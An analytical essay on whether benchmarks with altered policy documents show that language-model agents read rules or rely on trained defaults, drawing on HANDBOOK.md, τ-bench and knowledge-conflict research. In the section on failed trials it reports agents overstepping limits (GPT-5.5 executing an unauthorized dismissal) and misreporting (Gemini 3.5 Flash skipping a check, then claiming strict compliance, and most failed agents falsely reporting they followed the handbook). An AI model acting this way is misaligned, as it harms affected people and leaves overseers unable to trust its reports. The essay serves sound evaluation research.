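# Do altered policy documents test whether language models read rules, or what they already assume?

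## What an altered policy document is, and which cases can tell reading from assumption

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Companies now use such models for office work such as answering customers, checking expenses and changing bookings. They give the model a policy document, which sets out the rules for that work, and tell it to apply those rules to each case. Researchers can measure how often a model decides cases as the policy requires by using a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with known answers.

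Some test makers change the rules in a policy document before testing a model on it, for example by moving a deadline or requiring a different manager's signature. Otherwise, a model that already knows the usual rule could answer correctly without using the document. It is not obvious that the change prevents this.

### How a model gets its rules

The simplest way to give a model a policy is to paste the whole text into the system prompt, the block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) did this for a simulated online shop and a simulated airline. The model works as an agent that talks to a customer, played by a second model, and can call tools that look up orders or issue refunds. The template in the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), has a few lines telling the model that it is a customer service agent and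 must always follow the policy, with a slot below them for the policy text. Under the shop's policy, for instance, an agent can cancel an order only while it is pending, and must send the money for a return either to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has.

Real policies can be much longer. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the policy prompts of real applications at up to about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In other designs, the agent has to fetch the policy because it isn't in the prompt. The refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) must look up the order, read the refund policy for that item and confirm that the customer is eligible before it moves any money. Such an agent can fail by never opening the policy. Putting the policy in the prompt prevents that failure,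 but the model may still not use the text.

### Defaults, and why test makers change the rules

The shop policy in *τ²-Bench* has no deadline for returns. An order can be returned once its status is "delivered". Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle after 40 days and the agent refuses because the return window has closed. The agent is applying a default, the rule a model uses when the document has none on the point.

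A model's defaults come from its training. Shops publish thousands of return policies, and many use the same few numbers. For example, *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark built on ambiguous retail policies, includes a clause paraphrased from Amazon's policy that allows returns of most products within 30 days of delivery. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the linguist R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues gave a general reason to expect trouble from this. They argued that because models learn by predicting words, the probability of an answer as text should affect performance even on tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as forming an acronym. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found a smaller effect in o1, a model OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. Neither paper is about policies, so applying their findings to refund windows is an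 inference, though a fairly small one.

Some designers already write prompts as though they expect the model's default assumptions to affect its answers. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of buyers and sellers, the customer service agent's prompt marks the return policy as mandatory, adds "do not invent", and forbids the agent to state any return period not in the policy.

When the document does have a rule, and the rule differs from the default, the model faces a knowledge conflict: what it learned in training disagrees with what its input contains. (*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the longer name "context-memory conflict", to keep it apart from contradictions between two parts of the input and from contradictions within what the model learned.)

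If the policy in a test never changes, a model can do well without reading it, by guessing or memorizing the rules. Yao and colleagues chose shops and airlines partly because policies for them are easy to write from common sense, which also makes the rules easier to guess. Liu and colleagues deliberately made models memorize policies to avoid long prompts. They trained the models on up to 30,000 worked examples from an artificial policy, then replaced the policy in the prompt with an identifying number. On one of the simpler policies, the open model Qwen-2.5-32B completed 7 percent of tasks with the document in its prompt and no training. After training, it completed 98 percent with no document to read.

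Liu and colleagues then changed the rules. On a harder policy, an untrained copy of another model, Qwen-3-32B, scored 53 percent with the document in its prompt. Trained copies given a complete new policy in the prompt solved at most 2 percent of tasks under one training method and 8 percent under the better one. When the researchers replaced only some of the rules, which is closer to what test makers do, copies trained with the better method reached 25 percent and the others stayed at zero. Success rates can't show whether the trained models were still following the old rules or had become bad at using any new ones. Either way, a good score on the fixed policy would have been a poor predictor of how these models handle a document they have not seen.

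To make altered policy documents, the test maker starts from an original policy, the base document, and writes variants in which some operative rules or thresholds differ. Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) did this for every task in *HANDBOOK.md*.

### One refund at three dates

For example, a shop's base document allows refunds for 30 days after purchase. A test maker writes a variant that changes only the refund window, to 45 days. Three customers ask for refunds on purchases they made 20, 38 and 60 days ago. We assume for now that the model's default is the 30-day rule.

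| Days since purchase | Answer under the default (30 days) | Answer under the variant (45 days) | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | refund | refund | agreeing |
| 38 | no refund | refund | discriminating |
| 60 | no refund | no refund | agreeing |

Only the 38-day purchase is a discriminating case, one in which the written rule and the default give different answers. The purchases at 20 and 60 days are agreeing cases, because both rules give the same answer. A model that ignores the variant and assumes 30 days would correctly pay the 20-day customer and turn down the 60-day customer, scoring two out of three.

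For a deadline, the discriminating cases are purchases older than the shorter window but no older than the longer one, which here means days 31 to 45. If the test maker spreads purchases evenly over days 1 to 60, then 15 of the 60 discriminate, and the model that never reads scores 75 percent. If the variant had moved the window to 33 days instead, only three would discriminate, and the same model would score 95 percent. So we need to know how many cases fall between the two windows, not just that the threshold was changed.

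Agreeing cases turn up unplanned in realistic tests. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent handles a refund for a faulty headset. The customer bought it on November 5, the date is November 21, and the agent correctly works out that 16 days have passed, which is inside the policy's 30-day window. But it would have reached the same answer if the window were 45 days, or if it had merely assumed a 30-day window, so the case is almost no evidence that the agent read the deadline clause. The same transcript offers better evidence elsewhere, because the policy has a rule few people would guess, which sends customers with certain risk flags to a supervisor, and the agent recognized that this customer needed the special review.

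A model's default may not match the 30 days in the base document. If a model assumes 60 days, the 38-day case no longer distinguishes reading from assumption, because the model pays whether it follows the document or its default. The 60-day case now does. A test maker who alters a base document without checking what the model assumes may therefore choose the wrong cases.

A right answer at 38 days doesn't prove that the agent read the policy either, because an agent that gives every customer whatever they ask for would also pay out.

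### What a wrong answer at 38 days can mean

If the model refuses the 38-day customer, it may have assumed a 30-day limit, or it may have applied the wrong clause, such as one that gives 30 days for exchanges. This second kind of error is well documented. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested models on real airline baggage fees, rules for basketball trades and signings, and US income tax. In one basketball case, a model gave a team below the league's salary cap an exception meant for teams above it.

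The model may also have found the 45-day clause and miscounted. October 28 to December 5 is 38 days, so overcounting by eight days would put the purchase past the limit. That is a large error, but models make small ones in much simpler arithmetic. In a tax problem from *RuleArena*, a model multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 and got an answer $20 too high.

The customer's message can also mislead the agent. In one conversation in *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer who had paid for a tablet with a gift card asked for the $989.70 refund to be sent to a Mastercard. The agent agreed, although the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file. In the refund example, the customer might write that they know they are past the 30 days and would settle for store credit. An agent that grants the credit has decided the case wrongly, just as an agent with a 30-day default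 would. But it may have taken the number from the customer's message rather than from training.

A score on altered documents therefore combines at least three abilities. The model must find the 45-day clause, which may involve opening a file and passing over similar-looking clauses. It must then apply the clause by counting the days, comparing them with 45 and issuing the refund. It must also set aside a contrary default, using 45 days even though it would otherwise have expected 30.

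Zhou and colleagues separately measured how well models find the rules they need and how well they apply them. On the easiest airline problems, with no worked example in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 70 percent of the rules it needed and applied 93 percent of those correctly. It got the final fee right in only 4 percent of problems, because missing one rule makes the total wrong. The model dates from 2024, so these figures are out of date, but measuring the two steps separately is still useful. The study did not measure whether models set aside a default, and its rules gave little reason to. They came unaltered from American Airlines, the basketball league and the tax authority, so a remembered rule should mostly match the written one.

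The artificial policies of Liu and colleagues are at the other extreme. One rule requires the agent to submit the largest of three values: an attribute from a customer's profile, 24 and 14. A model seems unlikely to have a default for that, so a model that gets it wrong has failed to find the rule or to apply it.

In ordinary policies the abilities are harder to separate. Under the baggage rules in *RuleArena*, a bag that is both too heavy and too large incurs only the higher of the two surcharges. In one example, a model added a $200 charge to a $30 charge and billed $230. Zhou and colleagues count this as a failure to recall the rule. That may be right, but a model that assumed fees are added together, as they usually are, would also have billed $230.

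Research outside policy work gives some support to the idea that setting aside a default is a separate ability. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) covers mathematics problems and puzzles with unusual instructions, and describes models that can follow the instructions but still revert to the familiar version of the problem. If the same happens with policies, a model could find the 45-day clause, be able to count 38 days correctly, and still refuse the refund.

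Most published error breakdowns don't show whether a model fell back on its default. Yao and colleagues sorted 36 failed runs of GPT-4o in their simulated shop. In 55 percent the agent gave a tool or the customer wrong information, in 25 percent it made the wrong decision under the rules, and in 19 percent it left part of the request undone. A default could have caused any of the wrong decisions, and perhaps some of the other failures, but these categories don't show whether it did. To estimate how often a model falls back on its default, a tester has to know which wrong answer the model gave and in which kind of case.

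Few authors have argued directly about what a score on altered documents shows, but there are three possible views. The first is that changed rules make remembered and typical policies useless, so a model can score well only by reading the document it has. The second is that models keep answering from their defaults even when given the changed rule, so a low score partly measures how strong those defaults are. The third is that changing a rule can also make a document easier or harder to use, so scores on different variants don't measure the same thing.

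## The case that altered rules force a model to read

The strongest support for the view that altered rules force a model to read comes from HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark that Panavas and colleagues built at Surge AI, which makes training data and tests for AI developers. Its 65 tasks are set in ten fictional companies. In each task, an agent must do routine office work, such as dealing with the day's email or asking an insurer to approve a treatment, by following the rules in a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages.

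The requests contain little detail. Half are 53 words or shorter, and some ask the agent to do little more than handle today's email according to the handbook. The agent has to find that handbook among the company's files, where it may be a PDF, a Word document or a web page. It then works in simulated email, chat and calendar systems, making about 30 tool calls per run on average, so a rule it read at the start may not matter until much later.

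### Ten handbooks, changed 65 times

Experts in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing wrote ten base handbooks by adapting real policies from their industries. For every task, a builder then made a separate variant, so no two tasks have the same set of rules.

The changes target the rules that decide the task. A lab result may be valid for six months in one handbook and twelve in another. Other changes affect the dollar amount above which a manager must approve an expense, the subject line an insurer wants on an email, or who may authorize firing an employee. For example, a clause that lets either of two named people approve a firing may name different people in the next variant or require two signatures.

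Panavas and colleagues grade the results with 824 criteria, each a small program that inspects the files, messages, tickets and calendar entries the agent left behind. Of these, 592 check that the agent did something the handbook requires, and 232 check that it avoided something forbidden, such as emailing an insurer when the handbook says to wait. A task has about 13 criteria on average, and a trial passes only if the agent meets all of them.

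### The argument

In its post introducing the benchmark, Surge AI draws a strong conclusion from this design. A model can't get through by matching the handbook to a familiar pattern, and "has to actually read and apply the document in front of it". Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. A model that does not use the handbook must take its rules from memory of that document, or from knowledge of what such policies usually say.
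2. In every task, at least some of the rules that decide the result differ from what the model would remember or assume.
3. The criteria follow the changed text, so an answer based on the remembered or usual rule fails.

If all of this is true, only an agent that uses the handbook can pass.

The builders wrote the criteria to match the variants, so the third premise holds except where an answer key has an error. The first premise is nearly right, but it leaves out the rest of the simulated company. An agent might copy the format of an old ticket, or work out from earlier messages who usually approves what. In two tasks, the files include an outdated copy of the handbook. An agent that opened that copy could read it carefully and still give the old rule's answer, so an outdated answer doesn't always come from memory.

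The second premise is the most open to doubt. The builders changed each rule relative to the base handbook, but the paper describes no check of what models already assume. Because the base handbooks adapt real policies, a change will often move a rule away from common practice, but it could also move the rule closer. If a model assumes that lab results stay valid for six months, a variant with a six-month limit doesn't test whether the model read the clause.

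Having several variants of each base handbook helps here. If a lab result is eight months old, a model that assumes the same limit for both a six-month handbook and a twelve-month one will get one of them wrong. This only works if the tasks for both handbooks include such a result, though, and each base handbook has only six to eight tasks.

Altered rules are better at forcing a model to read when the new details are hard to guess. An agent could guess a $5,000 threshold much more easily than the name of a fictional university's employee relations specialist or the exact subject line an invented insurer requires. Models have no default for that name or subject line, so an agent that gets either right almost certainly found it in the organization's files, most likely in the handbook.

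### What a pass shows, and what a failure shows

Like cases, criteria can be discriminating or agreeing, and meeting a criterion is good evidence that the agent used the handbook only if the criterion is discriminating. HANDBOOK.md contains criteria that an agent can meet without reading anything. In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for departing university employees. Three of the eight criteria check that the right interviews are on the calendar at the right times, and a fourth checks that the agent added exactly three events. The other four check that the agent left the mailbox, the staff roster and the ticket system alone, so an agent that did nothing would meet them.

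Strict grading solves much of this problem. In the refund example, the model that assumed 30 days would score zero if the tester gave credit only for getting all three customers right. Likewise, a model can't pass a HANDBOOK.md task on agreeing criteria alone if the task has at least one discriminating criterion. Most tasks probably have one, given where the builders made their changes.

Failures are much less informative than passes, because the work is hard even for an agent that reads. In an invented example, an agent that uses the handbook passes a task 40 percent of the time, and an agent that ignores it passes 5 percent of the time by luck. A pass is then eight times as likely from the agent that used the handbook, but a failure is only about 1.6 times as likely from the one that ignored it (95 percent versus 60 percent).

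An agent arranging the exit interviews could follow the handbook perfectly and still fail because it missed one employee's reply. The person who wrote the university's procedure amends it by email, employees reply with times they can't make, and the requester rules out today and tomorrow. Even when an agent did ignore the handbook, the failure alone doesn't show that it had a default rule in mind, since it may have had none.

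### Protection against memorized handbooks

One argument for altered documents is that they guard against contamination, which happens when test material ends up in a model's training data. Some test makers deal with this by regularly replacing their questions. Panavas and colleagues rely on the variants instead, because a model that has memorized a base handbook would still have to read the variant for a particular task to find the altered rules. They contrast this with *τ-bench*, where all the tasks in a domain share one short policy that a model could learn through repetition.

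This protection was probably unnecessary for the models that Surge AI tested at release in June 2026. The companies are fictional and the handbooks were new, so even the base versions are unlikely to have been in those models' training data. The training data could still have covered ordinary industry practice, so the changes made the June test harder to pass from memory only where they departed from that practice. This is a narrower benefit than the contamination argument implies.

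Surge AI has released all 65 tasks, including the variants and the grading programs, in a form that developers can also use for training. A later model trained on them could learn the variants themselves, much as the models of Liu and colleagues learned an artificial policy well enough to work without it. No one has shown that this has happened, but the contamination argument holds fully only for unpublished variants, so a tester who wants to rely on it next year should write new ones.

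### The scores

At release, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 21.9 percent of trials at its highest reasoning setting. In July, Panavas and colleagues reported results for 30 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Claude Fable 5 led with 36.2 percent at its highest setting and 34.2 percent at its default. The other 28 all scored below 24 percent.

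Those scores are already out of date. In late November 2026, Surge AI's ranking page for *DAYJOB* and its other benchmarks showed Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 52.3 percent on HANDBOOK.md. Gemini 4 Carbon had 49.8 percent. A copy of the *DAYJOB* page from earlier that month also listed xAI's Grok 4.7 at 44 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 36.6 percent.

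If the second premise holds for most tasks, the best agents now use the handbook successfully in about half of their trials. A test with a familiar policy could not have supported that conclusion. The failures in the other half could range from never opening the file to making a single mistake at the end.

Panavas and colleagues also calculated a more lenient score, which lets an agent miss one criterion per trial. Some leading models scored roughly twice as high on this measure. Opus 4.8 at its highest setting rose from 21.9 to about 46 percent, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose only from 21.5 to about 32 percent. A large share of failed trials therefore missed only one criterion.

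The lenient score is not a better measure of reading, because it lets models pass despite some of the errors that are most useful for telling reading from assumption. With one miss allowed, the model that assumed a 30-day refund window would pass the set of three customers. The same could happen in any HANDBOOK.md task with only one discriminating criterion. Panavas and colleagues note that the missed criterion is often an approval, a required hold or a limit on what the agent may touch, and builders changed rules of this sort when they made the variants.

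The effect of extra reasoning is harder to interpret. Raising the reasoning setting increased Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, made no difference for GPT-5.5 and lowered the Chinese model GLM 5.2's score by 2.7 points. Panavas and colleagues suggest that more reasoning helps when a model has missed an inference, but not when it has failed to read something. With four trials on each of 65 tasks, 3 points is about eight of 260 trials, which could easily be chance.

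### What agents did when they failed

The records of failed trials contain more evidence of the cause than the scores do. Panavas and colleagues read a number of them and found four recurring patterns.

In the first pattern, the agent follows a request that the handbook doesn't allow. A vice president at the fictional university emailed an order to fire an employee immediately. Under the handbook, a dismissal requires written authorization from the HR director or one named specialist, and neither had given it. GPT-5.5 carried out the full dismissal in all three trials that Surge AI describes. It filed the ticket, requested final pay, told IT to cut off the employee's access and announced the departure on the company's chat system. In one trial it searched for the written authorization, found none and went ahead anyway.

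An agent that searches for an authorization has evidently read the rule requiring it. A remembered policy is also an unlikely cause. Many companies require HR to approve a dismissal, so a model that ignored this handbook and applied a typical one might well have stopped. GPT-5.5 may have assumed that a senior executive's order is enough. That could be called a default, but it concerns whom to obey rather than what dismissal policies require.

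In the second pattern, the model runs a check and then acts against the result. A finance handbook requires a manager's approval, posted in a particular chat channel, for any item over $5,000. A junior analyst posted the approval for their own $7,500 expense. Opus 4.8 noticed the amount, found the message and looked up five user profiles to see who had written it. It then confused the analyst with the company's finance controller and cleared the expense.

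Here too, a default assumption would probably have given the right answer. Most companies don't let employees approve their own expenses, so an agent with no handbook should also have objected if it knew who had posted the message. Opus 4.8 knew the rule but was mistaken about who had posted the message.

A default could most easily explain the third pattern, skipping a check and assuming it would have succeeded. In one task, a pharmacy's handbook says that lab results must be no more than six months old when the agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment. If they are older, the agent must put the request on hold. The patient's sample dates from September 29, 2025, and the task takes place on March 30, 2026, one day past the limit. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the lab report, then wrote that it had strictly followed the procedure.

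Panavas and colleagues reasonably classify this as a skipped check. But an agent that assumed results last twelve months would also have sent the request, and might have seen no need to open the report because the date is in the file's name. The agent could also have used the correct six months and miscounted by a day. A lab result from thirteen months earlier would help separate these explanations. An agent relying on a twelve-month rule should stop, while one that never checks dates would send the request again.

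The fourth pattern is that nearly every failed trial ended with the agent confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook. Many of these reports cited the sections the agent had broken. So a tester can't find out whether an agent used a rule by asking it. A correct section number suggests that the agent opened the document, but not that the section affected what it did.

Panavas and colleagues conclude that the handbook affects current models like any other source they have looked up, and that its influence fades as the job goes on. The dismissal and the expense both fit that description. If most failures are like these two, HANDBOOK.md mainly measures whether an agent can follow a rule throughout a long job, and the same agents might do just as badly with the unaltered base handbooks.

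The paper gives no count for each failure pattern, so it is hard to know how typical its examples are. Its way of sorting failures also wouldn't reliably identify defaults, because an agent that applied a usual rule without looking it up would probably count as having skipped a check. Panavas and colleagues describe reading only failed trials, but the claim that agents must read the rules to pass is about successful ones. The records of the successful trials could at least show whether the agent opened the right handbook before it acted.

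### Three missing measurements

Panavas and colleagues do not report how models score on the ten base handbooks. If a model scored clearly higher on the base handbooks than on the variants, on otherwise identical tasks, its default assumptions would be one likely reason. If it scored equally well on both, the changes probably aren't what makes the benchmark hard.

They also report no runs with the handbook removed. Such runs would most directly test Surge AI's central claim that an agent can't pass without reading, and anyone with the released tasks could easily do them by deleting the file and rerunning the tasks. A score near zero would strongly support the claim. Half of the configurations scored 10 percent or less in July, so a score of 10 percent without the handbook would mean that a model could have earned a good part of its July result without reading it.

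Finally, neither the main text nor the appendices report the share of the 824 criteria on which the base handbook and the variant lead to different results. This share would only approximate what a tester needs, because a model's default may differ from the base handbook. But it would show whether the typical task depends on one changed rule or on ten, and so how likely an agent is to pass by guessing.

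### Revising tasks after watching models attempt them

The task builders ran models on each task repeatedly and revised the criteria until they judged the grading fair. They changed criteria that rejected solutions based on a correct reading of the handbook or accepted obviously wrong ones. This should make the scores more trustworthy, because without these revisions some failures would be the fault of a badly written checking program.

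The process may still find some mistakes more easily than others. Suppose a builder changes the refund window from 30 to 45 days but forgets to update the criterion for the 38-day customer, which still requires a refusal. If the models read the handbook, they pay the refund and fail, so the builder investigates and fixes the criterion. But models that assume 30 days refuse and pass, which gives the builder no reason to check. An error that matches the models' default assumption is therefore more likely to go unnoticed, and it rewards the behavior the benchmark is supposed to penalize.

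Revision could also remove criteria that discriminate well. When several models give the same wrong answer, a builder may decide that the clause was ambiguous and either rewrite it more clearly or accept both answers. Sometimes the builder is right, but models that share a default would also give the same wrong answer, so some of the removed failures could have been the most informative.

How much either effect matters depends on details that Panavas and colleagues don't give, including which models the builders used and how many criteria they changed. If the builders used models that were later ranked, the revisions may also have favored the way those models read a clause. Outsiders could check this with a list of the revised criteria and the answers that models gave before each revision.

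## The case that models fall back on what they already assume

The argument that altered rules force a model to read depends on the assumption that a model will use a new rule once it has read it. Research on knowledge conflicts gives reasons to doubt that. In these experiments, models often give the answer they learned in training even when a passage of a few sentences in the prompt contains the relevant fact. If models treat policy documents the same way, one that has read the 45-day clause could still refuse the customer at 38 days.

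Most of the researchers were not studying policy benchmarks. The model typically only has to answer a question, such as who directed a film or how large a drug dose can be. Applying the findings to refund windows is therefore an inference, and some studies support it better than others.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

In an early test of the idea, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of 11 kinds of task that models already did well. Models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, for example, or work out what a program does in a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. The way to solve each task stays the same, so a model that has learned a general method should do about as well on the changed version.

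GPT-4 and three other models of the time did consistently worse on the changed versions, though usually better than chance. To check that a model had understood the new rule, the researchers also asked a much easier question that depends on it, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the main task. A policy tester could do the same by asking, in a separate conversation, how long customers have to return an item. If a model answers "45 days" but refuses the customer who returns an item after 38 days in the test, it can find the rule but doesn't use it.

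How common the new rule was also mattered. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Distance mattered more for guitar tunings, where GPT-4's chords generally got worse the further the tuning was from the standard one, except for one popular alternative. If refund windows work like number bases, a model may switch more easily from 30 days to 60, a fairly common window, than to 37.

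Models that did well on the ordinary version of a task also tended to do well on the changed one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, so a gap in performance between the two versions doesn't separate models that reason from models that recite. Some of the gap may also exist because a changed task can be harder in itself, rather than because models fall back on defaults. The researchers acknowledge, for example, that base-11 addition involves an extra digit.

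### Changing a fact by a little or a lot

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how far a document departed from the truth. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and dates, each with a page that contained the answer, and then altered that answer. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names to versions that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd.

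Six models answered each question with and without the page. The table shows what three of them did when either the page or the model's earlier answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Which source was right | Kept its own answer | Followed the page | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | its own answer | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus | the page | 4.2% | 90.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | its own answer | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% |
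| GPT-4o | the page | 4.1% | 90.3% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3 | its own answer | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3 | the page | 4.1% | 79.3% | 16.6% |

Wu, Wu and Zou tested whether models can reject a false source, so they count following an altered page as an error. Claude Opus did best of the six models by that measure, keeping its own answer in 58.5 percent of the cases where the page was wrong. A policy tester, who wants models to follow the altered page, would rank it last for the same reason.

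In every row of the table, the page contradicts the model's default answer. Claude Opus followed the page about 90 percent of the time when the page was right and 31 percent when it was wrong, so a contradiction alone doesn't make a model fall back on its default. The study measured two other factors that seem to matter.

The further a value on the page was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 milligrams when it had no page to read. It adopted the page's figure when that was 30, the true maximum, or 45. When the page gave 3, 12 or 300, it answered 20.

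The other is confidence, which the researchers estimated from the probability a model gave to the words of its own answer. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the page, depending on the subject. A default that appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, such as a 30-day return window, should therefore be harder to displace than one that appeared rarely.

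The percentages probably overstate how often a model would ignore a policy. The standard prompt was only an instruction to answer using the retrieved text. With a stricter prompt to use only that text, GPT-4 followed it more often, and its confidence had less effect on whether it did. Policy benchmarks usually use strict prompts like this.

### Finding a changed fact and using it

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established which of two conflicting answers each model believed, keeping only the questions it answered consistently. They then gave the model passages that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one that a dance party did.

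The effect of a contradiction depended on the task. Contradictions did no harm when the model only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question. The open model Qwen2.5-14B scored 78 out of 100 with agreeing passages and 81 with absurd ones. When it had to pick one of four answers using only the passage, its accuracy fell from 87 percent with agreeing passages to 70 percent with plausible contradictions and 42 percent with absurd ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on this task between agreeing and absurd passages.

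So these models could find the sentence and still fail to choose the answer it supported, as one would expect if setting aside a default is a separate ability from finding a rule. But Sun and colleagues don't break down the wrong answers on this task, so some may not have matched the model's original belief. The effect was also uneven. The small model OLMo2-7B lost less than 2 points with absurd passages. For Mistral-7B, the paper's figures conflict. Plausible contradictions lower its accuracy from 65 to 29 percent in one table and raise it from 45 to 58 percent in another.

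A newer study, Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), seems to contradict these results. It gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single false sentence about a film, book or person. When told to answer only from the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time across 100 questions. When told to use their own knowledge instead, they followed the false sentence in 6 to 71 percent of cases. This is the hardest result in the literature to reconcile with the fallback view, because a policy benchmark also tells the model which source to follow.

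The disagreement probably comes from the difference in tasks. A model that reads "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter" and has to name the director only needs to copy a name, and Sun and colleagues also found no harm on copying tasks. In the case of the 38-day customer, the clause contains the number 45 but not the answer, so the model has to use the number in a calculation and then act on the result. The age of the models can't explain the disagreement, since three of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, are older than GPT-5.2.

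Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested questions with such an extra step. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise about cause and effect, then asked a yes-or-no question that combined it with something the model already knew. When the premise repeated common knowledge, such as that heavy rain causes flooding, accuracy was between 90 and 100 percent. When the premise was new but contradicted nothing obvious, accuracy fell to between 60 and 75 percent. In one example, the premise was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the model had to say whether heavy rain improves his health. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, accuracy was close to 50 percent, no better than guessing.

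If the default and the stated premise gave different answers to every question, a model that always used its default would score near zero rather than at coin-toss level. The answers look more like a mixture, and Yamin and colleagues describe them as swinging between the stored fact and the stated one. Their prompt also invited models to extrapolate beyond the premise, which no sensible policy prompt would do. The study is better evidence that a further reasoning step becomes unreliable when the premise contradicts a model's default than of how often a model would misapply a refund window.

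### When the model has already answered

Jeripity Venkata also tried the false sentences without telling the models which source to trust. Given only the sentence and the question, four of the five models nearly always followed the sentence. He then put the model's earlier answer into the conversation and told the model that a new source disagreed. On the best-known third of the facts, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 71 percent of the time, down from 99 percent. On the most obscure third, it still followed the sentence 95 percent of the time.

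This could matter for agents that have to look up the policy themselves. If an agent tells a customer that returns close after 30 days and only then opens the document, its default assumption is already in the conversation. An agent has less opportunity to do this when a benchmark pastes the policy into the system prompt, so the same model could appear to have a stronger default in a benchmark that makes it look up the policy.

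Liu and colleagues trained a policy into a model and then changed some of its rules. With the better of their two methods, success under the partly changed policy rose from 9 to 25 percent as the training examples increased from 1,000 to 30,000. If training had only strengthened the old rules against the new ones, success should have fallen. But most of the policy had stayed the same, so a better memory of it would have helped with every unchanged rule. Isolating the effect of a stronger default would require the results for the changed rules alone.

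### Customs that match a model's default and customs that differ

Research on social customs comes closest to comparing agreeing and discriminating cases. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. By Indonesian custom, the host puts the present aside to open later.

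The researchers asked three open models for advice without giving them any information about the country or the custom, and treated each model's answer as its default. Then they stated the true custom and recorded whether the model's advice followed it. The figures below are ranges across the three models for 70 of the countries, excluding Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

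| What the prompt stated | Custom matches the default | Custom differs from the default |
|---|---|---|
| The custom only | 93.7–96.5% followed | 61.2–66.6% followed |
| The custom and the country | 97.6–99.0% followed | 88.4–91.8% followed |

When the prompt gave only the custom, the models followed it about 30 points less often if it went against their default. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. The model reads a rule and applies it to a situation, as in a policy test, so these results are more relevant to refund windows than most. Defaults seem to have a real effect, but a fairly small one when the rule comes with a reason to believe it.

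The gap doesn't measure defaults alone, however. Arif and colleagues count a custom as differing from the default whenever the model's first answer didn't fully match it, even if the answer only left the custom out or gave it as one option among several. Such answers made up 17 to 27 percent of all first answers. Some of those situations may also have been harder to advise on for reasons unrelated to any default.

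The researchers also stated false customs, which are in one way closer to altered policies because the test maker invented them. When the country was named, a false custom displaced a correct answer in 74 percent of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 77 percent for Gemma-3-12B and 49 percent for Qwen-3.5-27B. Qwen gave the correct advice in 48 percent of cases when the prompt simply stated the false custom, but in only 5 percent when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs. When the user expressed doubt about the custom, Qwen resisted it in 91 percent of cases.

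A policy document in a system prompt has at least as much authority as a guidebook. If models respond to that authority in the same way, they should accept most altered rules, and their default assumptions should explain only a small share of failures. The failures that Panavas and colleagues described in HANDBOOK.md also suggest this, since a model that assumed a typical policy would often have given the right answer.

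The models retained the correct custom even when they accepted a false one. In Llama and Gemma, the researchers blocked the internal connections through which the stated custom influences the answer. In situations that the models could answer correctly from the country alone, the correct advice then returned in 89 percent of cases for Llama and 86 percent for Gemma. A model that follows a 45-day clause may likewise retain the default 30-day rule. It could then apply the clause early in a long job and revert to the default later, though nobody has tested this with policies.

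### What this predicts for thresholds

If a model makes mistakes only when it falls back on its default, the accuracy it loses is the share of discriminating cases multiplied by how often it falls back on its default in those cases. One example is a model that assumes 30 days, tested on the 60 customers whose purchases are 1 to 60 days old.

A small, plausible change should rarely make a model fall back on what it already assumes, and the test will seldom detect it when that happens. If the window moves to 45 days, 15 of the 60 cases can distinguish a model that reads the rule from one that relies on its assumption. A model that relies on its assumption in a tenth of those 15 cases loses 2.5 percentage points overall. Anyone comparing its scores on the base document and the variant would probably call them equal.

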